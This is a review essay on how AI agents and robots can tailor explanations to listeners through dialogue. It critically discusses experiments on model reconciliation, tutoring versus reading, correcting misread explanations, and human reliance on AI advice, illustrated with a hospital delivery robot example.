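Their results are weak evidence about human understanding. The learner remembers every example, never contradicts one and doesn't get tired of tests. It succeeds if it classifies every case correctly, whether or not it understands why the rule holds. A nurse could learn from examples which route the robot takes at each hour of the day and still know nothing about the door. The comparison between the two teachers does apply to explanation, because the teacher with 200 examples lacked only knowledge of the learner.

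### Estimating what the listener believes

People adjust their explanations to what they think the listener believes. Shvo and colleagues cite experiments by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants did this when explaining the same thing to different people. An agent needs some way to estimate what the listener believes, and its estimate, like a person's, can be wrong.

The easiest way for an agent to estimate what a listener is missing is to assume that she knows nothing, or that she has a version of the agent's own model with some details left out. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest this for systems with no earlier data and little time to interact. They add that such assumptions work better when the listener can respond, because the agent can learn from her questions where the assumption was wrong.

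An agent with some evidence can put numbers on its uncertainty. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) gives each statement in the listener's model a weight. The probability of any possible situation is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the statements that are true in it. If the only statement is "route C is closed", a weight of 0 makes it 50% likely in the porter's model, and a weight of 2 makes it e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, likely.

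The agent looks for an explanation that makes its decision more probable in the listener's model and conflicts as little as possible with what she believes. Suppose the robot could support its claim that C is open by saying either that the manager signed off the work or that it drove through an hour ago. The porter firmly believes that the manager is away, so she should find the second reason easier to accept. The method assumes the weights are already known, though. Vasileiou and colleagues note that an agent can approximate the listener's model from past interactions, but a robot meeting the porter for the first time has no past interactions to use.

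The agent may have interacted with other people, though. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) proposed learning directly which messages make an agent's behaviour understandable, without working out what anyone believes. Observers read some messages about a robot, watch it act and mark each step as understandable or not. A program learns to predict these marks from the step and the messages. The agent can then look for the set of messages that takes the least effort to communicate and is predicted to make every step understandable.

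The method assumes that the order of the messages doesn't matter, which is doubtful given how much order affected people in the maze experiment. It also assumes that the new listener thinks like the observers. If nearly all the observers knew that route C was open, the program would learn that mentioning the door and the lift is enough, and it would send the porter the same message that has failed him all along. Learning from a population improves the first guess about a stranger, but it can't show how he differs from that population.

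The agent has to rely on the listener to find out what is missing, and the listener's response may be hard to interpret. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that sometimes makes a detour to its docking station. A new employee marks the detour as puzzling, so the robot explains that it recharges there. She is still puzzled, because she wrongly believes that its battery is full. The robot could tell from her response which action surprised her, but not that she was wrong about the battery.

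Luo, Studer and Dastani, in *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, show how an agent could learn what a listener is missing just from whether she understood the last explanation. In their logic, she understands an explanation only if she has grounds for every fact in it and can follow every step from one to the next. If she says yes, the agent can conclude that she has all of these parts, but if she says no, it can conclude only that she lacks at least one. For an explanation with three parts, there are eight possibilities for which parts she has, and a no rules out only one. The agent would then do well to try a shorter explanation, so that her next answer rules out more.

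In the previous section's dialogue framework, a listener who is told a fact accepts it and gives up whatever conflicts with it. In Luo and colleagues' framework, hearing a fact gives her no grounds for it, and she learns by connecting things she already had grounds to believe. If the nurse has read the notice about the door's opening hours but hasn't connected it with the time, the robot can help by pointing out that it is past six. If she knows nothing about the door, the robot has to find an explanation that starts from something else. Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation ends with the listener having grounds for the agent's claim, as long as the agent has some explanation she would understand. Their proof doesn't guarantee that the conversation will be short or that such an explanation exists.

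An agent can also test its listener instead of asking whether she understood. In *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, 2018), the teacher gives a learning program exams to estimate what it has learned so far, and the program learns faster than it would without a teacher. Few nurses would put up with exams from a delivery robot, but an exam can catch some misunderstandings that asking would miss. Suppose the robot tells a nurse that "A and B are no good for the trolley this evening", and she takes this to mean that the whole east side is shut. She will say that she understands, and the robot will record that she does and plan its next explanation on that mistaken assumption.

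## Whether the exchange helps or only the extra information

A listener's questions can help an agent find out what the listener is missing. Asking might also help the listener directly, because people may learn more from an answer they asked for than from the same words given unprompted. If so, an agent should invite questions even when it already knows what to say. If not, an agent that knows what the listener needs can put everything in one message, so the listener doesn't have to ask.

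Most comparisons can't show whether the exchange itself helps, because people in the dialogue group usually receive more information and spend more time on it. In the Roomie experiment, for instance, the single message very likely left out most of the facts on the test.

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) controlled for the time participants spent but not for the information they received. They showed 120 people explanations that marked the parts of a picture that had most influenced an image classifier's prediction. Half then discussed an explanation in a typed conversation with what they thought was an AI system, though a human expert wrote the replies. The others studied the same kind of explanation alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

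Everyone took the same test before and after. For each of five images, three classifiers gave the same answer for different reasons, and participants had to pick the most accurate classifier from the explanations alone. For example, a classifier that recognized a Siamese cat by its head and body was a better choice than one that relied on the background. Some participants saw explanations from LIME, and others saw heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM.

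| Explanation method | Correct choices with conversation | Correct choices with reading alone |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% before, 53% after | 37% before, 40% after |
| Grad-CAM | 82% before, 92% after | 81% before, 79% after |

The conversations clearly helped, but they contained a lot of information that the page did not. Participants asked 397 questions, mostly about the basics of machine learning and how the explanation methods work. The average conversation had about 27 turns of 14 tokens (words or parts of words) each, so a person could read it in about two minutes. If a third group had spent part of its 15 minutes reading other people's conversations, the experiment could have shown how much of the gain came from the information in them.

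Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, ran a similar test with real chatbots and 60 people in three equal groups. One group talked to a chatbot trained to discuss such explanations, another talked to the general model it was built from, and the third read without a chatbot. People who used the trained chatbot improved the most, both on the test and in their own ratings. Both chatbots let people ask whatever they liked, so the difference between them probably came from the quality of their answers. Three annotators who rated a sample found the trained chatbot's answers more accurate and easier to understand.

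### How researchers match the content

A content-matched comparison gives both groups access to the same information and varies only how it is delivered. One way to do this is to give the group that can't ask questions a written copy of every answer the system could give. If the group that can ask still does better, extra information can't be the reason, though having less to read might be.

Researchers can also turn a dialogue into prose by replacing each question and answer with a statement. Or they can play one person's conversation to somebody else, so that both hear exactly the same words. Playing the conversation matches the information most closely, but the speaker chose those words to suit the first listener.

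All these designs leave out the benefit of dialogue that mattered most to the porter, which was that his objection revealed his false belief. In a content-matched experiment, the written message would already include the correction. The experiment would show whether talking adds anything once the message contains the right facts, but not how the robot could have known which facts to include.

### A full report against a menu of questions

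The income-classifier experiment by Mindlin and colleagues comes closest to a content-matched test of explanations for an AI system. As a baseline, participants first predicted the income group of ten people from their records. In the learning phase, they did the same for ten more people, and after each prediction they saw the classifier's prediction and an explanation. One group received a report that answered all the available questions. The other group saw those questions in the same order and clicked on the ones they wanted answered.

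The questions covered which attributes mattered most and least, what would reverse the prediction, and what would happen if a single attribute changed. After each explanation, participants predicted the result for a slightly altered record. Finally, they returned to the first ten records and predicted the classifier's output for each without explanations.

The interactive group did better on this final test (U = 998, p = 0.004), although the two groups had started out about equal. Pairing each of the 54 people in the static group with each of the 53 in the interactive group gives 2,862 pairs, and U is the number in which the static participant scored higher. The interactive participant therefore scored higher in about 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The p-value fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.007,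 which is still fairly strong evidence.

The groups did not differ in felt understanding, confidence or their predictions for the altered records. The prediction result is odd, because participants made those predictions right after seeing the explanations. Perhaps either format is good enough for a nearly identical case, and choosing questions helps people remember what they learned. Chance is a less likely explanation, since the final-test result would remain significant after correcting for four comparisons.

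The exclusions are a bigger worry. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed 107. They dropped people who rushed, failed the attention checks or didn't finish. They also dropped anyone who justified their final answers by "Work Life Balance", a random attribute the researchers had added to the records. The explanations always presented it as the least important attribute, so a person who relied on it had misunderstood the classifier. This exclusion removed some of the worst failures to learn, and if one format produced more of them, comparing the remaining groups is unfair. The final groups were almost equal in size, which suggests that the exclusions affected both about equally, if the groups also started out equal.

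The researchers also do not report each group's time separately, so participants in the interactive group may have spent longer on the explanations. Time is harder to match than content when people can choose how much to read.

The set menu makes the comparison cleaner, because the report contained the same answers as the chat. But the system also couldn't rephrase an answer or detect a misunderstanding, so the interactive group must have benefited from something simpler, such as choosing what to read or seeing one answer at a time.

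Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 people in the interactive group who understood the classifier best with the 15 who understood it least. The best performers asked more questions. They typically began with the most important attributes and then asked what would happen if particular ones changed. The worst performers more often started with particular attributes and stopped sooner. Across the group, asking about particular attributes correlated with the final score at r = 0.51. The questions may not have caused the learning, since keener participants may have both asked more and learned more.

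### Seven experiments with physics students

Research on tutoring has examined the same issue in more detail. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007), in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, used physics questions that call for an explanation instead of a calculation. One asked whether a light car or a massive truck feels the greater force when they collide head-on. (The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more.)

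In most of the experiments, students typed an answer, worked on its weaknesses and then saw a model answer. The dialogue groups worked on the weaknesses with a physics teacher or one of two computer programs, which asked them questions. If a student thought the car exerted no force on the truck, one program would ask, "Could the car possibly dent the truck?" The text groups instead read short lessons, which the researchers wrote by turning one program's longest possible dialogues into statements.

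| Experiment | Students | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Had studied college physics | At their level | Human tutors, programs and text about equal |
| 2 | Had studied college physics | Textbook passages for the readers | Program better than textbook |
| 3 | Had studied college physics | At their level, shortened | Program and text about equal |
| 4 | No college physics | Too advanced | Human tutor better than text |
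| 5 | No college physics | Too advanced, shortened | About equal overall, but human tutors better for weaker students |
| 6 and 7 | No college physics | Rewritten for beginners | Programs and text about equal |

In VanLehn and colleagues' first experiment, students who read a text scored about as well as those taught through dialogue, which the researchers had expected to work better. Multiple-choice scores, adjusted for earlier knowledge, were 79% with the text, 77% with human tutors, and 78% and 76% with the two programs. Students spent about an hour on the text, two hours with human tutors, not counting time spent waiting for replies, and nearly three hours with the programs.

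The second experiment shows how misleading an unmatched comparison can be. Students who used one of the programs scored 73%, while those who read textbook passages scored 61%, the same as students who received no teaching. This gain of about one standard deviation is weaker evidence for dialogue than it looks, because the same program had only tied with a different text in the first experiment. That text stuck closely to the problems, and its readers also wrote and corrected answers.

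Dialogue had a clear advantage over matched text only when the material was too hard for the students. In the fourth experiment, students who talked with a tutor scored 74%, those who typed to one scored 66%, and those who read the text scored 57%. The gap between talking and reading was 1.64 standard deviations, a very large effect for a teaching experiment. In the fifth, only students with low initial scores did better with a human tutor than with the text. After the researchers rewrote the material for beginners, the advantage mostly disappeared. One tutoring program still led to higher scores than the text on a fill-in-the-blanks test, but not on the multiple-choice or essay tests.

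VanLehn and colleagues explain this with the zone of proximal development, a term from developmental psychology for the range of tasks that a learner can manage with help but not alone. A tutor adds little when a student can understand the text alone, but can make a big difference when the text is slightly too hard.

The same probably applies to explanations from an agent. If the hospital robot says the lift on route B "fails the footprint check", the nurse will need to ask what that means, but she won't if it says the trolley doesn't fit in the lift. Dialogue can clear up an explanation that doesn't suit the listener, but the agent can also avoid the problem by wording the explanation better at the start, if it knows enough about the listener to do so.

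The experiment with the largest advantage for dialogue was also among the least controlled. The advanced text took some ideas for granted, such as treating horizontal and vertical motion separately, and a human tutor could explain them when a student got stuck. VanLehn and colleagues acknowledge that the tutors may have added information in this way, and they left human tutors out of the last two experiments because they doubted they could keep the content equal. Among the weaker students in the fifth experiment, those who used one of the programs scored no better than those who read the text (46% for both). Those who used the other program scored 59%, but there were only seven of them, too few to tell whether it worked better than the text.

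Students who talked with the tutor in the fourth experiment also worked for 167 minutes on average, compared with 85 for those who read. VanLehn and colleagues dismiss time as the explanation because they found no significant difference between these averages. That finding seems wrong, because the gap is more than five standard errors given the spreads they report. Extra time and extra information could both have contributed to the tutor's advantage.

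The ties don't prove that dialogue has no benefit, either. The first experiment was large enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation but could easily have missed a smaller one. In the third experiment, the program did better than the text on 14 of 17 adjusted measures, although no single difference was significant.

### Hearing the same words without being able to reply

In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had one person tell another how to arrange a set of abstract figures, while a third listened and tried to arrange them too. Both listeners heard the same words, but only the addressee could reply. The addressees were more accurate than the overhearers.

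*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) takes this as evidence that participants and overhearers understand in different ways. Participants build an understanding together, while overhearers only receive the result. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how partners settle what a phrase refers to. A listener who isn't sure may offer her own wording ("you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?"), and the speaker then confirms it or adds detail.

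The speaker carries on until the partner understands and then moves to the next figure, whether or not the overhearer has kept up. The overhearer can't ask for help, and the words she hears are meant for someone else. The experiment measures the combined effect of both handicaps. A message written for her would remove the second, so the result is better evidence against reusing one person's dialogue for another than against single-shot explanation. If a nurse read a transcript of the robot's conversation with the porter, she would have to go through an argument about builders and an absent manager when she only needed to know about the door and the lift.

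### Longer, equal or worse

An adaptive explanation changes as the agent learns about its listener. *SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) describes an agent that builds a model of its listener and uses it to choose what to say next. Mindlin and colleagues report that the agent explained a board game. They summarize a later test, *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp, 2023), as finding that adaptive explanations can improve objective understanding but may be less efficient and less satisfying because they take longer. Some of the gain in understanding may therefore have come from longer exposure. Mindlin and colleagues also cite work by Axelsson and Skantze, in which an agent explained art in a gallery and adaptive explanations did not consistently beat fixed ones.

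In the bicycle-rental pilot by Kruschel and colleagues, people with a chat assistant did no better than people with a page of questions and answers. Everyone worked with the same prediction model, and both groups predicted rentals better than the model did. This is weak evidence that dialogue adds nothing, because participants engaged only modestly with the help, and some of those with the chat assistant may hardly have used it. Also, if the 42 participants were split evenly, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

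In *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024), participants had 30 minutes to work out the goals and rules of a simulated nuclear power plant by operating it. Some could ask a computer or a humanoid robot what it would do next and why, while others worked alone. Those who worked alone ended up knowing more about the task.

Everyone in this study had the same practice time, and the people with an agent had more information, so neither time nor missing facts can explain why they learned less. They may have followed the agent's suggestions instead of testing the rules themselves. But only 11 people worked alone, compared with 22 with each type of agent. The computer group took part in Germany and the others in Italy, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

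### What the listener gains by taking part

The two best-controlled sets of results seem to conflict. People who chose their own questions about the income classifier did better than people who received a full report, but physics students who were tutored mostly did about as well as those who read a text. The difference between the texts may explain this. The physics students read short lessons one after another and usually wrote answers of their own, so their text already offered much of what makes a dialogue useful. The report on the income classifier gave people all the answers for each record at once.

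There are four plausible ways in which an exchange could help, and different experiments would be needed to separate them.

| Mechanism | How it could help the listener | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | She reads only what she needs | A full report against only the answers that a similar person chose |
| Active processing | She thinks harder about the answers | Choosing answers against reading the same answers in the same order |
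| Pacing | She takes in one piece at a time | A full report on one page against the same report one answer at a time |
| Repair | She can say when an explanation has failed | A chat that can rephrase its answers against one that can't |

Selection could explain the income-classifier result, since the people who clicked on questions could ignore the rest. But the programs in the physics experiments were also selective, mostly discussing only the flaws they found in a student's answer. The text covered every likely flaw, and students who read it did just as well in less time. The programs often failed to recognize correct statements, so they sometimes made students go over things they already knew. Selection may work better when the listener chooses, provided she knows what she needs.

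The evidence for active processing is stronger but uneven. VanLehn and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that students usually learned more from tutoring than from reading or watching, but usually learned about as much from instruction in which they also answered questions or solved problems. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* is named after this levelling off, where more interaction stops adding to what people learn. In one of the reviewed studies, by Craig and colleagues, a recorded lecture did as well as tutoring with the same content, and did better once the researchers added probing questions. In another, Chi and colleagues trained tutors to say less, so that students did most of the talking, but the students learned no more than before.

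However, in the sixth physics experiment, students who only read the text did as well as everyone else. Writing answers may matter less when the text is easy to follow. In the income-classifier study, both groups made a prediction before they saw each explanation, so the interactive group's advantage must have come from something besides predicting. An agent can prompt the thinking that goes into a prediction without a real dialogue. For example, the robot could ask the nurse to guess its route, then give her the same explanation about the door and the lift whatever she guessed.

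Research on segmented lessons suggests that pacing helps, since it found small benefits even when the system set the pace. Pacing could explain some of the income-classifier result, because the chat showed answers one at a time. If pacing were the main cause, a report with a "next" button would work almost as well as a menu of questions.

Repair depends most on a real exchange, because the agent has to respond to what the listener says. It probably helped Schober and Clark's partners, who could question a description until they understood it, and the physics students who were struggling with advanced material. But repair helps only when the first explanation has failed, so an average over all listeners can understate its value. If nine listeners in ten understand the robot's first message, allowing questions will barely change the average score, even if the tenth needs them to understand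 it. Similarly, in the fifth physics experiment, human tutors had no reliable advantage over the text across all the students, but among those who started with low scores, the tutored students scored 62% and the readers 46%.

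## Whether listeners know what to ask

A conversation can repair an explanation only if somebody notices that it has failed. The porter notices quickly, because the robot is heading for a corridor that he thinks is closed. But suppose the robot tells the nurse, "The door on route A is locked, and the lift on route B can't take the trolley." She assumes that the door is locked all day, when it only locks at six. Nothing she has heard or seen conflicts with her assumption, so she has no question to ask, and tomorrow morning she will tell a colleague to avoid route A.

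Gaps in knowledge seem to prompt fewer questions than contradictions do. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students taught research methods to undergraduates. In most of their questions, the undergraduates were checking whether something they already believed was right. About a third of the questions came from a problem they had noticed in their own knowledge. Contradictions and anomalies prompted 79% of this third, and gaps in knowledge only 17%. For example, one student thought the lines on a graph had to cross for an interaction to be significant, and asked about this when she saw a significant result where they didn't. The data include only the questions students asked, so they don't show how many problems students missed.

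Listeners may also choose not to ask. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that people look for information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. Someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks may skip its explanations because they think they already know how it works. Another user may skip a financial assistant's list of limitations because reading it would make them anxious. The paper draws on earlier psychology and has no new data, but its argument fits the map experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues, in which players often passed up an explanation they needed.

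### Reading too much into an explanation

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) calls an explanation "leaky" when people read it as answering questions it can't answer. Every explanation leaves out details of how it was made. It becomes leaky when the listener needs those details to judge whether a conclusion follows. The same explanation can therefore be sound for one purpose and leaky for another. The robot's message answers "why C this evening?" well, but it is leaky if the listener uses it to answer "can I use route A tomorrow morning?"

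Xuan and colleagues studied a neural network that scores applicants for a higher credit limit but takes no actions of its own. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them three explanations of one applicant's score.

| Explanation | What it shows | Common misreading | People who made it (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each factor raised or lowered the current score | It also shows what changing a factor would do | 4 |
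| Counterfactual | The smallest changes that would produce a different outcome | The factors that need to change mattered most to the current score | 7 |
| Individual conditional expectation (ICE) | How the score would change if one factor changed and the rest stayed the same | The factor with the steepest curve mattered most to the current score | 9 |

The last misreading is wrong because a factor with a flatter curve can affect an applicant's score more than one with a steeper curve. In a made-up example, each extra percentage point of on-time payments adds 2 points to the score, and each percentage point of available credit used subtracts 0.2, so the curve for payments is ten times as steep. An applicant with an average payment record scores the same on payments as the average applicant. But if they have used 80% of their credit and the average is 30%, credit use lowers their score by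 10 points relative to the average applicant.

The participants first saw the explanations one at a time and answered four questions about each, although no single explanation contained the answers to all four. They usually understood what an explanation showed, but when it lacked the answer, they rarely noticed and instead worked one out from their own assumptions. The interviewers had asked them for answers, which may have encouraged guessing.

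Next, the participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard that contained every answer they needed. Many still relied on one favourite explanation for everything. One person ranked the factors by their ICE curves, saw that the feature-importance chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance.

Finally, the participants used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Misreadings often persisted here too, because the chatbot didn't tell people why the explanation they had started with couldn't answer their question. After reading about feature importance, one participant still preferred to rank the factors by their ICE curves. Nine interviews can show that such misreadings persist, but not how often. Everyone had also formed their misreadings before seeing the dashboard or using the chatbot, so the interviews don't show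 whether starting with either would have prevented the misreadings.

### Correcting the first reading before adding a second explanation

Xuan and colleagues then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that starts from the explanation a person is already looking at. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know.
2. It checks whether the current explanation can answer that.
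3. If not, it tells the person so and gives the reason.
4. It presents an explanation that can answer the question, and describes why it is suitable.

Suppose the nurse asks the robot, "If A is locked, which way will you go tomorrow morning?" The robot works out that she wants to know about the morning (step 1) and finds that its message covered only this evening (step 2). It tells her that the message doesn't apply to the morning, because the door doesn't lock until six (step 3). It adds that it will take route A, the quickest route while the door is open (step 4). If it had replied only "route A", she might have concluded that somebody would unlock the door for it.

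The design draws on research that found people revise a false belief more readily when a text identifies it, explains why it is wrong and offers a correct alternative than when the text gives only the correct information.

In the Navigator, a language model interprets the questions and words the replies, while ordinary programs calculate the explanations. The model also has written notes on what each type of explanation is for, how it works and what it can't show. The researchers checked 100 of the questions people had asked and found that the model had chosen a suitable tool for 83 of them. A wrong choice, as in the other 17, could give the listener a new misunderstanding.

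### The experiment with 316 people

To test the Navigator, Xuan and colleagues assigned 316 people to six groups, three of which saw feature-importance charts and three ICE charts. For each type of chart, one group had only the chart and a short note about what it showed. A second group could also use a chatbot that performed the Navigator's first three steps, so it explained the chart's limits but offered no alternative. The third group used the full Navigator.

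Everyone practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones, without a chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The share of these six that people got right measures how well they recognised the explanation's limits.

| Chart and measure | Chart alone | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
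| Feature importance, recognising limits | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE, recognising limits | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The low scores with the chart alone suggest that the interviewers' requests for answers were not the main cause of the guessing. Here people could choose "cannot tell", but they still mostly drew conclusions the chart didn't support.

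Explaining the limits of the first explanation helped, and adding a suitable second explanation helped more. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a different explanation makes those limits clearer by contrast. This is plausible, although the experiment didn't test it directly.

The chatbot might also have taught people to choose "cannot tell" whenever they were unsure. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 60% overall, more than either group with the chart alone. But on the four feature importance questions that could be answered from the chart, people who had used a chatbot got about 80% right, compared with 67.6% for people with the chart alone, so they had learned more than that habit.

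Two of the overall scores for feature importance don't quite match the separate results. The overall scores are 49.3% with the chart alone and 76.0% with the full Navigator, but the separate results imply about 44% and 72%. The order of the groups is the same either way.

The groups rated the charts about equally easy to understand, with no significant difference, even though they differed greatly in how well they recognised the limits. People who learned the limits of the feature importance chart without getting an alternative rated it as less detailed than did people who saw only the chart. A designer who relied on such ratings might remove warnings that were helping people recognise the limits.

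The experiment shows that the Navigator can correct misreadings once people ask questions, but participants had to ask at least five about each practice applicant (the on-screen instructions gave the number as six). The researchers also told them to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and gave them sample questions about its limits. Of the participants' questions, 77.5% went beyond what the chart could answer, but that share is weak evidence of what people would ask on their own, because the researchers had encouraged such questions. Without that encouragement, the nurse might not bring up a mistaken belief, and the Navigator then couldn't correct it.

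The experiment also lacked a group that was given the limits in one static message. Xuan and colleagues argue that listing every limit in advance would leave people to work out which ones mattered. That is a reasonable concern about a long list, but the test covered only five kinds of question, and the interviews had already identified the common misreadings. A few sentences under each chart, with a second chart beside it, might have worked as well as the conversation. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. In the hospital, the robot could prevent the nurse's misreading by saying that the door on route A has been locked "since six".

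### Surprise as a prompt for questions

People seem to find follow-up questions most helpful when an agent does something they didn't expect. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Understanding Your Agent* with two simulated search-and-rescue agents, one clearing rubble and the other treating victims. Their system builds a decision tree that imitates an agent's behaviour, finds the rules that led to a particular action, and has a language model turn them into an explanation.

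Ten people read these explanations and could then question the language model for five minutes. They gave 40 judgements on whether the conversation had helped. They found the conversation helpful when the agent explored every room before dealing with any rubble or victims, which they hadn't expected, but not when it dealt with rubble or victims as soon as it found them, as most had assumed it would. The study is very small and measured only how useful people found the conversation, so it can't show that their questions led to better understanding.

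In the kitchen-robot study, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, 33 participants also rated their surprise on a five-point scale. Each extra point was associated with 3.3 times the odds of wanting an explanation, so someone with a 50% chance of wanting one would have about a 77% chance if they were one point more surprised. Participants in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) also wanted to know why an agent had behaved unexpectedly, to better understand how it worked.

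However, surprise depends on what the agent does, and an explanation can be wrong even when the action looks normal. In a separate study by Zhang and colleagues, 40 people compared pairs of explanations and chose the more helpful one. Half of the explanations from one of the weaker methods contained invented facts or reasoning. People's preferences were about the same whether or not an explanation contained such errors, even though they could see what the agent did next. They may have missed the errors or not minded them.

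A false belief can also make an agent's behaviour less surprising. A nurse who thinks the door on route A is always locked will find the robot's detour normal every evening. She will discover her mistake only if she sees the robot take route A in the morning.

### Who should lead the conversation

The simplest arrangement is to let the listener ask. This takes no time when she has understood, and it lets her choose what to find out. People working together do ask for explanations. *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024) examines messages between human teammates in a simulated emergency. Most explanation-related messages asked for clarification of a decision or action. This is good evidence that agents should be able to answer such questions, but it doesn't show how many misunderstandings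 the teammates never raised.

Alternatively, the agent can check whether the listener has understood, but how it checks matters. In the tutoring sessions, about a third of the tutors' questions were some form of "Do you understand?" Students answered "yes" to 57% of these, "no" to 7%, and didn't answer the rest. Students who more often said "no" tended to have higher exam scores (r = 0.42), probably because they were better at recognising what they didn't know. Others may have said "yes" out of politeness.

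Person and colleagues found that students' answers to questions about the subject were a better guide. The more often a student's answers were wrong, vague or missing, the lower their exam score tended to be (r = −0.52). But only a tenth of the exam questions covered the tutored topics, so these correlations are better evidence of who was a strong student than of who had understood a particular explanation.

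The robot could therefore ask the nurse, "Which route would I take with this trolley tomorrow morning?" If she answered "C", it would learn that she had misunderstood about the door. Few nurses would put up with frequent tests, so the robot should probably save such questions for when a misunderstanding would matter.

The agent also has to make good use of the answers. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had a language model explain a board game, black holes or the sleep cycle to 277 people. The study is a useful test of adding checks to a conversation in which the listener can already ask questions, although the model wasn't explaining an AI system's decisions. One version had instructions only to explain the topic, while the other also had instructions to monitor people's understanding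 and adapt to it.

The second version asked more checking questions, and its users rated it better at involving and adapting to them. But they averaged 74.6% on a comprehension test, compared with 75.1% for people who used the simpler version. With nearly 140 people using each version, an average benefit of more than about four percentage points is unlikely.

The model may have been poor at adapting its explanations. When people said they didn't understand the board game, its next explanations were harder to read on average, but only 14 conversations across all three topics had a usable example of such confusion. The researchers used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and current models might make better use of what they learn by checking.

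*SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes an agent that, like the earlier SNAPE agent, adapts to a model of its listener. Its model covers the listener's expertise, attentiveness and cooperativeness. The developers had not yet tested the agent with users.

In a third arrangement, the listener can ask at any time, and the agent also explains without being asked when it expects her to be surprised. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a framework by Gervasio and colleagues in which an agent offers an explanation if its next action departs from what it has done before, or would seem unusual or contrary to its plan. This would help a nurse who is puzzled but too busy to ask.

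Some evidence suggests that explanations offered in this way can help. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared explaining always, on request and never in a virtual search-and-rescue task. According to *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, they found that well-timed explanations improved the team's performance. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* reports an online experiment in which 72 people worked with a virtual robot that stayed silent, shared information, added explanations, or adapted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure. Participants generally trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and the researchers found no evidence that this increased participants' workload.

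The kitchen-robot study also proposes a simple way to predict which actions will surprise people, though it hasn't been tested with users. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that people expect to follow it. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. The hospital robot would explain its turn towards route C on the first evening and make the same turn without explanation on the second.

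The robot could keep a separate list for each member of staff, so that a new nurse would still hear the explanation. But the list records what the robot has explained, whether or not the listener understood it. If the nurse concluded on the first evening that the door on route A is always locked, the robot would still assume the nurse expects its turn towards C, and wouldn't mention the door again.

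## Whether dialogue leads people to rely on agents more wisely

A nurse who asks good questions and understands every answer still has to decide when to follow the robot's suggestions. On the evening of the spill on route C, she understood the robot's reasons but was wrong to let it leave with an urgent medicine. Supporters of dialogue hope that questioning an agent will help people spot such cases. But questioning could also just make people trust the agent more, and so follow its advice whether it is good or bad.

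Suppose the robot makes 100 suggestions, and the nurse decides well when she follows a good one or overrules a bad one.

| Nurse | Good suggestions followed | Bad suggestions followed | Good decisions if the robot is right 80 times | Good decisions if it is right 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 40% | 68 | 66 |
| With more trust | 90% | 80% | 76 | 62 |
| With better judgement | 90% | 20% | 88 | 86 |

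When she trusts the robot more, she overrules only 4 of its 20 bad suggestions instead of 12. Her decisions still improve overall, because the robot is usually right. With the less reliable robot, the same increase in trust makes her decisions worse. She follows 20 percentage points more of the good suggestions and 40 percentage points more of the bad ones, so the added trust helps only if the robot is right more than two thirds of the time. A rise in accuracy could therefore come from more trust or better judgement, and researchers can tell which only by measuring responses to right and wrong advice separately.

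### The loan experiment

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, took such measurements with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants judged ten applicants, first alone and then after seeing an AI classifier's prediction, which was right for seven of the ten. In a pilot, people without the classifier's help got about 60% right.

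One group saw only the predictions. Four other groups could also look at five kinds of explanation, such as which features mattered most and what change would reverse the prediction. They used one of these formats:

- a dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation
- a chat in which they clicked on prepared questions
- the same chat, steered towards the three features they had relied on in their first decision
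- a chat with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4, which accepted any typed question.

The researchers measured felt understanding with ratings. They measured objective understanding by comparing the three features each person named as most important with the system's own ranking. They measured trust with three questionnaire scales. For reliance, they recorded how often people who first disagreed with the system switched to its answer when that answer was right, and how often they kept their own when the system's answer was wrong.

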